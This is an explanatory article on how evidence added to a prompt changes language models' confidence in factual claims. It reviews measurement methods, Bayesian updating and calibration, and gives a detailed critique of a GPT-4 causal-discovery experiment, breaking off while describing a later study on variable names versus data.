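# How evidence in a prompt changes a language model's confidence in factual claims

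## What is a language model's confidence, and how is a change in it measured?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that has been trained on a very large body of text and continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt. When someone asks a model whether a factual claim is true, it answers from its prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which is stored in the billions of numbers that make up the network. People often add evidence to the prompt, such as a figure, a study result, a news report or somebody's opinion. This supplied evidence may reverse the model's answer or change only its confidence. For example, a model might be 60% confident in a claim without a trial result in the prompt and 85% confident with it. The shift is the difference between the two numbers, here 25 percentage points.

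Evidence most commonly enters prompts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and pastes them into the prompt before the model answers. The network itself does not change. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) describes the pasted text as a series of sentences that strengthen a given belief, weaken it or report evidence about it.

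### Reading a probability off a model

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token the network computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose a prompt includes an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", the logits of those two words are 3.00 and 2.15, and every other token has a far lower logit. Then "yes" is $e^{0.85}$, or about 2.3, times as probable as "no", so their probabilities are about 70% and 30%.

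That 70% is the token probability. In *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, Takayama, Okuda and colleagues (2024) measured token probabilities in OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked the model whether a change in one variable would affect another, allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers, and recorded the probability of "yes". This probability varied slightly between readings, so they averaged five.

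Outsiders can no longer get token probabilities from many of the best models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Google supplies probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, OpenAI supplies none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never supplied any. Much of the evidence on token probabilities therefore comes from older models or ones that anyone can download.

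A model can also be prompted to state its confidence as a number, called a verbalised probability. This works with any model, but the model samples the number as it does any other token, so the answer can vary between runs. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives an example in which "95" had a probability of 0.803, "90" had 0.179, and "98", "85" and "80" shared nearly all the rest. The average weighted by these probabilities is 94, but a single run would usually print 95, and about one time in six it would print 90.

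Models also use few of the values on a confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, arithmetic and common-misconception questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did. A stated number therefore partly reflects which numbers the model tends to write, and it can stay the same when the model's confidence changes slightly.

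A third way to measure confidence, which requires neither access to the network nor a stated number, is to ask the same question many times and count the answers: if seven in ten are "yes", the confidence is 70%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, 13 of which were variants of this method. When the model answers yes or no without reasoning first, the count is a slow estimate of the token probability, provided the sampling settings don't change the probabilities. When the model reasons first, the count is a separate measure, because each run takes a different route to its answer. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes; a model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time.

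### When the readings disagree

In studies of supplied evidence, "confidence" mostly means either an answer's token probability or the model's verbalised probability, and it matters a lot which one a study measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held fixed each model's answer, its verbalised probability and the judgement of whether the answer was correct. They changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five small open models and four question sets, the token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the token or the verbalised probability looked better calibrated.

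Those were free-text answers several tokens long, so the probability was split among many possible phrasings. When the models only had to pick a letter from a list, the comparison between the two readings changed much less for four of the five models, the exception being Qwen3.5-9B. A yes-or-no probability is therefore probably more robust than the headline figures suggest, but this can't be assumed for every model.

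Reasoning also affects what a confidence measurement means. A number requested before the model reasons estimates its chance of solving the question at all, while a number requested afterwards estimates the chance that the particular answer it reached is right. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that these are different quantities and need different training targets. Reasoning distorts token probabilities more. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that interprets images answered a question, then reasoned and answered again with its earlier attempt still in context. After one such round, the probability of its answer rose to nearly 100%, because the text already contained the conclusion and left little uncertainty about the next token. This could also have affected Takayama and colleagues' measurements, since GPT-4 wrote an explanation before it was asked the yes-or-no question.

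Neither number necessarily shows what the model believes. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) use token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, but say it is unclear whether these track any belief that would guide a model's actions. Verbalised numbers can be inconsistent. Freedman and Toni asked for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its negation, which should add up to 100%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the sum was off by more than 10 percentage points on 59% of claims. It is safest to compare a reading only with another of the same kind, under the same prompt.

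### How far evidence ought to move a probability

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, fixes the size of a correct update. The probability before the evidence is the prior and the probability after it is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. In this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, the rule is one multiplication:

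posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and a trial of the drug then comes out positive. If such trials come out positive 80% of the time when a drug works and 20% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. The prior odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of about 9.33, which convert to a probability of 9.33/10.33, or about 90%.

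Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 (using natural logarithms), the logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and the sum, 2.23, is the log-odds of 90%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this scale because it makes the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp. The network also works on this scale. In the yes-or-no example above, 0.85 is the gap between the two logits.

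The same trial moves different priors by very different amounts when the measure is percentage points:

| Prior | Posterior after evidence with likelihood ratio 4 | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | +30 | +1.39 |
| 50% | 80% | +30 | +1.39 |
| 70% | 90.3% | +20.3 | +1.39 |
| 95% | 98.7% | +3.7 | +1.39 |

A four-point shift can therefore be a full response to the evidence or a weak one, depending on the model's starting confidence. This is why tests of whether models follow Bayes' rule, such as the one by Imran and colleagues, usually measure shifts in log-odds. These tests also need a likelihood ratio, which most real evidence lacks. Jhang's test sentences are labeled only by whether they make the claim more or less likely, so Jhang declines to judge whether the shifts were too large or too small.

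### Calibration

A model can update by exactly the right amount from a bad initial estimate and still end up wrong. Calibration is a separate measure of how well a model's probabilities match reality. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80% should be true.

Two standard scores measure the error in a model's confidence, so lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of true claims, weighting each bin by its number of claims.

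Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to five claims, of which four are true, and 60% to five others, of which two are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. For the Brier score, the first five claims contribute 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 and the other five contribute 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten claims gives a score of 0.225.

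Suppose a second model gives 60% to every claim. Six of the ten are true, so its ECE is zero, even though its probabilities don't separate true claims from false ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A third measure, AUROC, captures how well a model separates the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The second model scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the first scores about 0.71. An improvement in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers have become more reliable. Dai and Wang add that when a model uses only two or three round numbers, most of the bins are nearly empty and the ECE becomes unstable.

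Researchers can also recalibrate a model's confidence, which changes the size of every shift. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They got the best match between confidence and accuracy by dividing the logits by 3.3 before applying softmax. With two options, this also divides the log-odds, and any shift in them, by 3.3, so a raw confidence of 99% becomes about 80%.

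### The same question, with and without the evidence

The basic experiment is to ask a model a question without the evidence, ask it again with the evidence, and subtract the first confidence from the second. Jhang uses a clean version of this design. Each item gives a one-line description of a scene and asks how likely some statement about it is. The second prompt repeats the first word for word and adds one line, "Here is something else you learned", with a sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. Jhang sent each question in a separate call, and repeated all the questions for 20 of the items to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

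The prior and posterior are collected in separate calls because a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Kumaran and colleagues included Gemma's first answer in the second prompt on some trials and replaced it with "xx" on others. Including the answer raised confidence in it by 0.21, although it added no new information about the city, and cut the rate at which the model switched answers from 32.5% to 13.1%. In a single chat, this effect would have been mixed into the measured shift.

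A fair comparison also keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Takayama and colleagues' comparison does not quite do this. Their main template told GPT-4 what a statistical algorithm had found and asked whether the finding was plausible. That makes no sense without a finding to report, so they wrote a different template for the condition without statistics. The difference between the two conditions therefore combines the effect of the statistics with the effect of the new wording. Kim and Kang's jump from 0.149 to 0.732 occurred without any evidence, and they attribute most of the accompanying change in their comparisons to the instruction text.

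One remedy is to replace the evidence with a placeholder. Kumaran and colleagues' second prompt described an adviser with a stated accuracy. In their neutral condition, they kept everything about the adviser except its answer, which they again replaced with "xx". When they also hid the model's own first answer, its final confidence differed from the value given by Bayes' rule by an average of 0.001, so the extra text had almost no effect by itself.

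No control helps when the first reading is already at the top of the scale. A model that writes 100% before it sees the evidence cannot go higher afterwards, and under Bayes' rule a probability of 1 should stay at 1 whatever the evidence. But the 100% often reflects a habit of rounding, as Gemini's 79% accuracy shows, so if confidence doesn't shift, the model may have ignored the evidence or may have had no room to respond. Extreme readings are common. In Jhang's three main models, between 25% and 42% of direct answers were at 5% or below or at 95% or above, and the newest model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, still had 25%. Kumaran and colleagues had the same problem with token probabilities. Advice that agreed with the model had an estimated effect of 0.17 on confidence when the first answer was hidden and 0.01 when it was visible, probably because confidence in the second case was already above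 0.9.

Jhang partly avoids this problem by giving the model a strengthening sentence and a weakening sentence for each claim, in separate calls, and taking half the difference between the two posteriors. This calculation doesn't use the prior, and it can still detect a fall in confidence when a claim starts at 100%. Jhang also tried asking for several weighted estimates instead of one, which produced fewer extreme answers. Converting to log-odds makes the problem worse, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. To get a finite figure, an analyst has to replace 100% with a value such as 99% or 99.9%. These values put the prior at 4.6 and 6.9 respectively, a difference larger than the whole effect of the drug trial.

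## What happens to the probability when the results of a statistical analysis are added to the prompt?

Research on this question began with an experiment by Takayama and colleagues, who wanted to improve causal discovery, the use of algorithms to work out from data which variables affect which others. These algorithms often make obvious mistakes, so the team asked GPT-4 to judge each possible link from its background knowledge and fed the judgements back into the algorithm. In most runs they also showed GPT-4 what the algorithm had found, a technique they named statistical causal prompting. Comparing those runs with the ones without statistics shows how adding the results shifted the probability.

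Takayama and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in February 2024 and published the final one in May 2025. The main experiments used a November 2023 preview of GPT-4, a model that is now three years old. The shifts in probability were very large and went in both directions, but several features of the design make it doubtful that the statistics alone caused them.

### How the algorithm finds a causal link

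A correlation between age and blood sugar is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one affects the other. DirectLiNGAM, the algorithm behind most of the results below, gets round this by assuming that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise:

$$x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij} x_j + e_i$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the causal coefficient of $x_j$ on $x_i$, and $e_i$ is the noise, which must not follow a bell curve. Suppose age raises blood sugar. If the algorithm predicts blood sugar from age, the errors are just the noise, which is unrelated to age. If it predicts age from blood sugar, the errors still depend on blood sugar, which suggests that the direction is backwards. With bell-shaped noise, both directions would look equally good. DirectLiNGAM uses such comparisons to find a variable that none of the others affects, subtracts its influence from the rest, and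 repeats until it has ordered all the variables. It then estimates the coefficients.

The method also assumes that there are no causal loops and no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Health data probably violate the second assumption, and a small sample adds chance errors. Takayama and colleagues resampled each dataset 1,000 times and reran the algorithm to see how stable its output was. A bootstrap probability of 0.327 means that the algorithm found a link in 32.7% of the reruns. This isn't the probability that the link exists, because an algorithm with a wrong assumption can produce the same error in every rerun.

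### From the algorithm's output to a probability

For each ordered pair of variables, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers ran the algorithm and the bootstrap.
2. They put the output into an assessment prompt, together with a sentence on what it implied for the pair in question, and asked GPT-4 whether this was plausible given its expert knowledge.
3. GPT-4 wrote an assessment.
4. They pasted the assessment prompt and GPT-4's reply into a yes-or-no prompt, which presented the reply as an expert's, and asked whether modifying one variable would affect the other.
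5. They read the token probability of "yes" five times and took the average.

The model mostly followed the instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". In about 1,400 of 1,650 measurements, the two words together had more than 99% of the probability. The full method forbids the link if the average is below 0.05, forces it if the average is 0.95 or more, and runs DirectLiNGAM again under these constraints.

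Takayama and colleagues compared five versions of the assessment prompt, which they call Patterns 0 to 4. The last column of this table shows the conclusion stated in the sentence for one pair, the effect of age on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months.

| Pattern | Statistics in the prompt | Verdict on age → HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
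| 1 | The links that the algorithm drew | May be no direct impact |
| 2 | Every link that appeared in at least one rerun, with its bootstrap probability | May be a direct impact, with a bootstrap probability of 0.327 |
| 3 | The links that the algorithm drew, with their causal coefficients | May be no direct impact |
| 4 | Bootstrap probabilities and causal coefficients | May be a direct impact, with a bootstrap probability of 0.327, but the coefficient is likely to be 0 |

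Patterns 2 and 4 describe any link with a bootstrap probability above zero as "a direct impact". The same analysis of the same data therefore led to opposite conclusions about HbA1c, depending on the pattern.

### The health-screening results

The most revealing data came from 123,151 unpublished health-screening records of workers at engineering and construction contractors. GPT-4 couldn't have memorised these records, but its training text surely described the relationships in them, which probably affected the answers it gave without statistics. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues found that two models with public training text were good at recognising causal relations that occur frequently in that text.

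On the full dataset, DirectLiNGAM finds that age affects HbA1c, though with a coefficient of only 0.02. To get a case where the algorithm fails, Takayama and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 records until DirectLiNGAM and two other algorithms all missed this link. In that sample, DirectLiNGAM reversed the link, with HbA1c affecting age, so the evidence on it was wrong by design.

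The table gives GPT-4's probability of "yes" for four effects of age. Medical research supports links between age and body mass index (BMI), HbA1c, and at least one of systolic blood pressure (during heartbeats) and diastolic blood pressure (between heartbeats).

| Link | No statistics (0) | Links only (1) | Bootstrap (2) | Coefficients (3) | Both (4) | Bootstrap probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
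| Age → HbA1c | 0.986 | 0.170 | 0.723 | 0.046 | 0.176 | 0.327 |
| Age → BMI | 0.901 | 0.076 | 0.093 | 0.306 | 0.037 | 0.166 |
| Age → diastolic pressure | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.926 | 0.308 |
| Age → systolic pressure | 0.626 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.235 | 0.795 | 0.550 |

Adding the statistical results lowered GPT-4's confidence in the BMI and HbA1c links in every pattern. For HbA1c, the drop from 0.986 to 0.046 could have made the method exclude a real link, because it would force the link at the first value and forbid it at the second. The published version of the paper treats this as a failure and warns that statistical prompting can push the model's judgement in the wrong direction.

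The seven variables form 42 ordered pairs. Adding statistics moved GPT-4's probability across 50% for 8 of these pairs with links only, 5 with bootstrap probabilities, 10 with coefficients, and 9 with both bootstrap probabilities and coefficients. Of these 32 reversals, 23 went from "yes" to "no". The other 9 went from "no" to "yes", including the probability that HbA1c affects BMI, which rose from 0.000 without statistics to 0.996 with bootstrap probabilities.

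Public data from German weather stations gave similar results. Without statistics, GPT-4 put the probability that latitude affects temperature at 1.000. This fell to 0.011 when the prompt listed the links that DirectLiNGAM had drawn, but stayed above 0.95 with the prompts that included numbers. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 was really unsure whether latitude affects temperature, so a low probability of "yes" may partly reflect how it interpreted the task.

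Some probabilities didn't change. In every pattern, GPT-4's probability that any of the other six health variables affects age was 0.000, even though the algorithm had drawn a link from HbA1c to age. The probability was also 0.000 for effects on latitude, longitude and altitude in the weather data. These effects are impossible, whereas "age affects BMI" is only well supported, and there are always reasons to doubt that an effect is direct.

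### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Adding the statistics lowered the probability for age → HbA1c from 0.986 to 0.046. The odds fell from 0.986/0.014, or about 70, to 0.046/0.954, or about 0.048, a factor of about 1,460. For Bayes' rule to produce this shift, the algorithm's output would have to be about 1,460 times more probable if age has no effect on HbA1c than if it has one.

That is far more than the output can justify. The algorithm reported no link. Even if it always leaves out links that don't exist, a ratio of 1,460 would require it to miss a real link no more than once in 1,460 samples. But it left this link out in 67.3% of the bootstrap reruns. If it misses real links of this strength about that often in samples of 1,000 records, the ratio is at most 1/0.673, or about 1.5, and GPT-4's confidence should have fallen from 98.6% to 97.9%.

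The 67.3% is probably too high, since the researchers picked the sample because the link was missing from it. Suppose instead that the algorithm normally catches 90% of such links. Then the ratio is at most 10, and the confidence should have fallen to about 88%. This is still generous. On the weather data, DirectLiNGAM found only two of the six accepted links and drew ten that aren't accepted. It left out 4 of the 6 real links (67%) and 14 of the 24 non-existent ones (58%), so a missing link was no evidence against a causal effect there. (These are small numbers from a different dataset, so they are only a rough guide.)

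The figure of 1,460 depends on taking the token probabilities at face value. Takayama and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7, which divides the logits by 0.7 and makes the probabilities more extreme. They assume that the probabilities they recorded include this effect, and undoing it would reduce the ratio to about 164. If GPT-4's log-odds also had to be divided by 3.3, the correction for overconfidence that worked best for Gemma in the experiment on city latitudes, the ratio would be only about 5 and the probability would fall from 71% to 34%. Nobody knows whether that correction would suit GPT-4. The shift looks too large at any of these ratios if the bootstrap miss rate is about right, but the excess could be modest.

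The odds GPT-4 gave to the link with diastolic pressure rose even more. Its probability went from 0.001 to 0.926, which multiplies the odds by about 12,500 (or anywhere from about 8,000 to 25,000, because 0.001 is rounded). Yet the link's bootstrap probability was only 0.308, slightly less than the 0.327 for HbA1c, where GPT-4's confidence fell under the same prompt pattern. The algorithm had drawn the link to diastolic pressure in its main run, so the prompt gave a non-zero coefficient for it and a coefficient of about 0 for HbA1c. This difference might explain why the two probabilities moved in opposite directions, but when the prompt included the coefficient without the bootstrap probability, the probability for diastolic pressure rose only to 0.095.

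The probability for systolic pressure fell from 0.626 to 0.207 when the prompt included the bootstrap probability and to 0.235 when it included the coefficients, but rose to 0.795 when it included both. It's hard to think of a consistent way of weighing the evidence that would produce this pattern, so chance is a simpler explanation.

### What else could have caused the shifts?

GPT-4 wrote only one assessment for each pair in each pattern, and all five readings came after the same text. The average therefore removes the small fluctuations in the token probability, but not the variation between assessments. What the experiment needed was

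$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(\text{yes} \mid a)$$

where $a$ runs over every assessment that GPT-4 might have written in response to the prompt. Takayama and colleagues measured $P(\text{yes} \mid a)$ for a single $a$. Their estimated standard error, about 0.013 for averages near 0.05 or 0.95, covers only the repeated readings.

The missing variation can be very large. In a later simulation that altered the supplied coefficient for age → HbA1c, the probability was 0.049 with a value of 1.25 and 0.983 with a value of 1.30. The model called the link biologically plausible in both assessments, but was more cautious about the size of the effect in the one that led to the lower probability. Such a small change in the coefficient should make almost no difference, and Takayama and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to randomness in text generation. The odds differ by a factor of more than 1,100,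 nearly as large as the 1,460 above, so generating another assessment from the same evidence could have produced most of that earlier shift.

I don't think chance explains everything, though.

For age → BMI, the probability was 0.901 without statistics and 0.306 or less in all four patterns with statistics. Each of these five probabilities rests on a single, separately written assessment, so the 0.901 could be the outlier.

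Takayama and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling this variation practically impossible to quantify, because the sum can be estimated instead of computed. Generating 20 assessments per prompt and averaging the resulting probabilities would give a standard error of at most about 0.11, enough to tell 0.9 from 0.1.

The change of template is also a problem, because only the prompts with statistics stated a finding for GPT-4 to judge. A model that tends to find whatever it reads plausible would lean towards "no" after "no direct impact" and towards "yes" after "a direct impact", whatever the statistics were. The HbA1c results partly fit this, with probabilities of 0.170 and 0.046 after the negative finding and 0.723 and 0.176 after the positive one. The BMI results don't, since the lowest probability, 0.037, followed a positive finding.

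The two prompts also covered different claims, a direct impact in the assessment prompt and a "direct or indirect impact" in the yes-or-no prompt. If age raises BMI and BMI raises HbA1c, then age affects HbA1c even without a direct link. A missing arrow in the algorithm's output is weak evidence against the broader claim, so the correct shift was probably even smaller than calculated above. GPT-4 may have considered indirect effects in other cases. For a dataset on cars, its probability that engine displacement affects acceleration was at least 0.859 in every pattern, although the reference graph links the two only through horsepower.

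### Do other models show the same shifts?

Takayama and colleagues also tried two versions of GPT-3.5, a later GPT-4 preview and GPT-4o. They tested all 25 combinations of one model writing the assessment and another (or the same one) answering yes or no, but only on the weather data and without statistics in the prompt. The experiment shows that other models can supply useful background knowledge to the algorithm, but it can't show how their confidence responds to statistics, so the evidence for the shifts comes from one model.

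There seems to be no published replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later work, *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, Susanti and Färber (2025) put observational data into the prompt for causal discovery, whereas Takayama and colleagues had supplied only an algorithm's conclusions. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that such results are highly sensitive to prompt design and that supplying observational data doesn't guarantee reliability. This is consistent with the erratic numbers from GPT-4 but doesn't show whether a current model would produce them.

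Token probabilities are often unavailable for the best current models, so a replication could instead repeat the whole procedure many times, with a new assessment each time, and count the "yes" answers. This would take more compute than five readings of one token, but it would also average over the assessments, which the original experiment did not do.

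## Does the probability follow the number that is supplied?

The health-screening prompts with and without statistics also differed in wording, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-4 responded to the numbers themselves. Takayama and colleagues also ran a test that kept the wording the same and changed only the value. They replaced the causal coefficient or the bootstrap probability of one link in DirectLiNGAM's output for the health-screening data with a value of their choice, then put the altered output through the same procedure as before.

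The first set of prompts varied the bootstrap probability alone from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which took 11 prompts per link. The second varied the coefficient alone from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which took 81. The third showed both statistics, in every combination of 10 bootstrap probabilities and 21 coefficients, which took 210. The data were standardised, so a coefficient of 1 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause raises the effect by one standard deviation.

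### Impossible links and accepted links

The first simulation covered three impossible effects, those of BMI, waist size and HbA1c on age. GPT-4's probability for these effects stayed below 0.00001 whatever number was supplied, and even a bootstrap probability of 1 made no visible difference.

That is the right answer, but we can learn little from it about whether GPT-4 used the number. Age depends only on a person's date of birth, so the prior should be close to zero, and even strong evidence would leave the probability close to zero. A rise from one in a billion to one in 50 million would still look like zero, although it is a shift of 3.0 in log-odds, more than twice the effect of the drug trial in the earlier example. Takayama and colleagues fitted straight lines to the probabilities, not the log-odds, so their fits can't rule out a shift of that size.

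The second simulation covered four effects of age that medical experts accept. The researchers started from the full dataset, in which the algorithm finds all four. The table gives the slope of the line they fitted for each link, with its standard error in brackets. The slope for the bootstrap probability is the change in GPT-4's probability as the supplied value goes from 0 to 1, and the slope for the coefficient is the change when the supplied coefficient rises by 1.

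| Link | Bootstrap slope, shown alone | Coefficient slope, shown alone | Bootstrap slope, both shown | Coefficient slope, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age → BMI | +0.02 (0.13) | −0.05 (0.03) | +0.60 (0.06) | −0.07 (0.03) |
| Age → systolic pressure | −0.81 (0.20) | −0.06 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.05) | −0.01 (0.02) |
| Age → diastolic pressure | −0.37 (0.18) | −0.03 (0.02) | +0.44 (0.07) | +0.05 (0.03) |
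| Age → HbA1c | −0.14 (0.23) | +0.10 (0.02) | +0.53 (0.06) | +0.19 (0.03) |

(Some of the paper's captions swap the two patterns that show a single statistic, so this table follows the rows of the regression table. The paper also labels the bracketed values as root mean squared errors, but they match the standard errors that these designs would produce.)

The prompts with both statistics give the clearest evidence that GPT-4 responded to the value. For three of the four links, a higher bootstrap probability raised GPT-4's confidence, and each of the three fitted slopes is more than six times its standard error. With a coefficient of zero, the fitted probability that age affects HbA1c rises from 0.23 to 0.71 as the bootstrap probability increases from 0.1 to 1.

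Without the coefficient in the prompt, this response disappeared. For systolic pressure it reversed, with the fitted line falling from 0.78 when the algorithm never found the link to slightly below zero when it always did. Takayama and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. It may be chance, because the slope rests on only 11 assessments. A result this extreme would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time in a single test, but the table has 16 slopes, so the chance of at least one such result is closer to 5%. The reversal does not appear for systolic pressure in the 210 prompts that included both statistics. For BMI, though, the slopes of +0.02 and +0.60 differ by about four standard errors, so including one number probably did change how GPT-4 responded to the other.

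The coefficient slopes are harder to interpret because the yes-or-no question was whether age has an effect in either direction, so a coefficient of −1 supports "yes" as strongly as +1 does. A model that used the coefficient perfectly could produce a V-shaped graph with an average slope of zero, so the small slopes in the table don't show that GPT-4 ignored the size of the effect. Only the HbA1c link has clearly positive slopes. For that link, GPT-4's probability often came close to 1 when the coefficient was positive and rarely did when it was negative, which fits the medical evidence that blood sugar rises with age. GPT-4 seems to have used the sign to judge whether the finding was believable, which is roughly the task it was given in the assessment prompt.

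### How much of the movement is noise?

The jump described earlier, from 0.049 at a coefficient of 1.25 to 0.983 at 1.30, comes from this simulation. GPT-4 wrote similar assessments in both cases, describing how insulin resistance increases and insulin production declines with age, mentioning factors that the analysis might have missed, and recommending further research. The assessment that led to 0.983 contains at least as many reservations as the other. Takayama and colleagues point to its more positive tone, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody could have predicted the two probabilities from the texts.

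The most suspicious thing about these coefficients is that they exceed 1, which neither assessment mentions. If age is unrelated to the other causes of HbA1c, a standardised coefficient of 1.25 means age accounts for 1.25², or 156%, of the variation in HbA1c, which is impossible. The algorithm's real estimate was 0.02.

This pair is an extreme case, which the researchers picked out of 80 neighbouring pairs. The standard errors give an idea of the typical noise. The standard error of a slope is

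$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter of the readings around the line and $c_i$ are the supplied coefficients. For 81 values between −2 and 2 the denominator is about 10.5, so the standard errors in the second column of slopes imply a scatter of 0.22 to 0.28. Some of this could be a real response that a straight line misses, but Takayama and colleagues describe the fluctuations for HbA1c as large and irregular, so most of it is probably noise.

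A single before-and-after comparison subtracts one such reading from another. If each reading has a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and a shift would have to exceed roughly 0.7 for noise to be an unlikely explanation. Only 7 of the 16 shifts for accepted links in the health-screening table are that large. Even those can't be relied on individually, because two nearly identical prompts differed by 0.93. Averaging 20 assessments before and 20 after would lower the threshold to about 0.16.

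### Evidence or just a number?

Even if a model responds consistently to a number, that doesn't prove it treated the number as evidence. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call this anchoring, and language models show it too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six models, among them Llama-2-7b and the much smaller gpt-neo-125M, and found that higher anchors generally raised their estimates, with occasional reversals in Llama-2-7b. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the logit of the correct option with the logit of the option that matched the irrelevant number. The difference tracked how strongly the number affected the models' choices.

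Experiments that supply a statistic need a control for anchoring, the tendency of an answer to move towards a number in the prompt even when the number is irrelevant. Suppose a prompt reports a bootstrap probability of 0.9 for a claim and the model gives a confidence of 90%. That answer may be a response to the strength of the evidence, or it may be an effect of anchoring. A second prompt could include the same 0.9 as an irrelevant figure, such as the bootstrap probability of a link in an unrelated dataset. Only the shift in confidence beyond what this second prompt produces would count as a response to evidence.

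Another option is to reverse the scale. "The algorithm found the link in 90% of reruns" and "the algorithm missed the link in 10% of reruns" are the same evidence, so a model that interprets them correctly should give the same answer to both. Anchoring on the 10% would lower the second answer. Takayama and colleagues ran neither control. Their measure is probably less exposed to anchoring than a verbalised probability, because the model answers "yes" or "no" rather than a number, but that is a guess.

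### When the numbers fix the answer

In the simulations, nobody knows what GPT-4's probability should have been for any given coefficient. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using prompts in which the numbers determine the correct probability. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model has to continue the sentence with the colour. The token probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o's was 99.7%.

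The researchers tested 12 chat models on 165,000 marble problems, as well as word problems with the same structure, such as lightning striking one of two kinds of tree. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. A rule that always gives 70% to the outcome with the larger count scored 0.15 on the marbles and 0.17 on the word problems. The best model scores were 0.30 and 0.48, respectively. On the word problems, no model beat the cruder rule of giving that outcome 100%.

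The GPT models mostly put nearly all the probability on the colour with the larger count, so their probabilities reflected which count was larger but not by how much. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the colour with the larger count when white came first in the prompt, but when white came second, it tended to choose the first colour regardless of the counts.

The models tested date from 2024, and they were asked to continue a story rather than judge a claim. A current model that reasons before it answers could easily divide 99 by 197. The result matters mainly for studies that use the token probability of a one-word answer, as Takayama and colleagues did. If this probability jumps to nearly 100% as soon as the prompt slightly favors one answer, a small difference in the evidence, or in the wording of an assessment, can move it most of the way between 0% and 100%.

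### Variable names against data

In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) tested what happens when the numbers in a prompt contradict what the model already associates with the variables' names. They asked five models, all from 2023 or earlier, to find the causal links in nine well-known datasets. They removed the data from some prompts, and in others kept the data but replaced the names with nonsense words such as "bryoto". They also swapped the numbers between variables without changing the names, so that the data supported the reverse of the true links.

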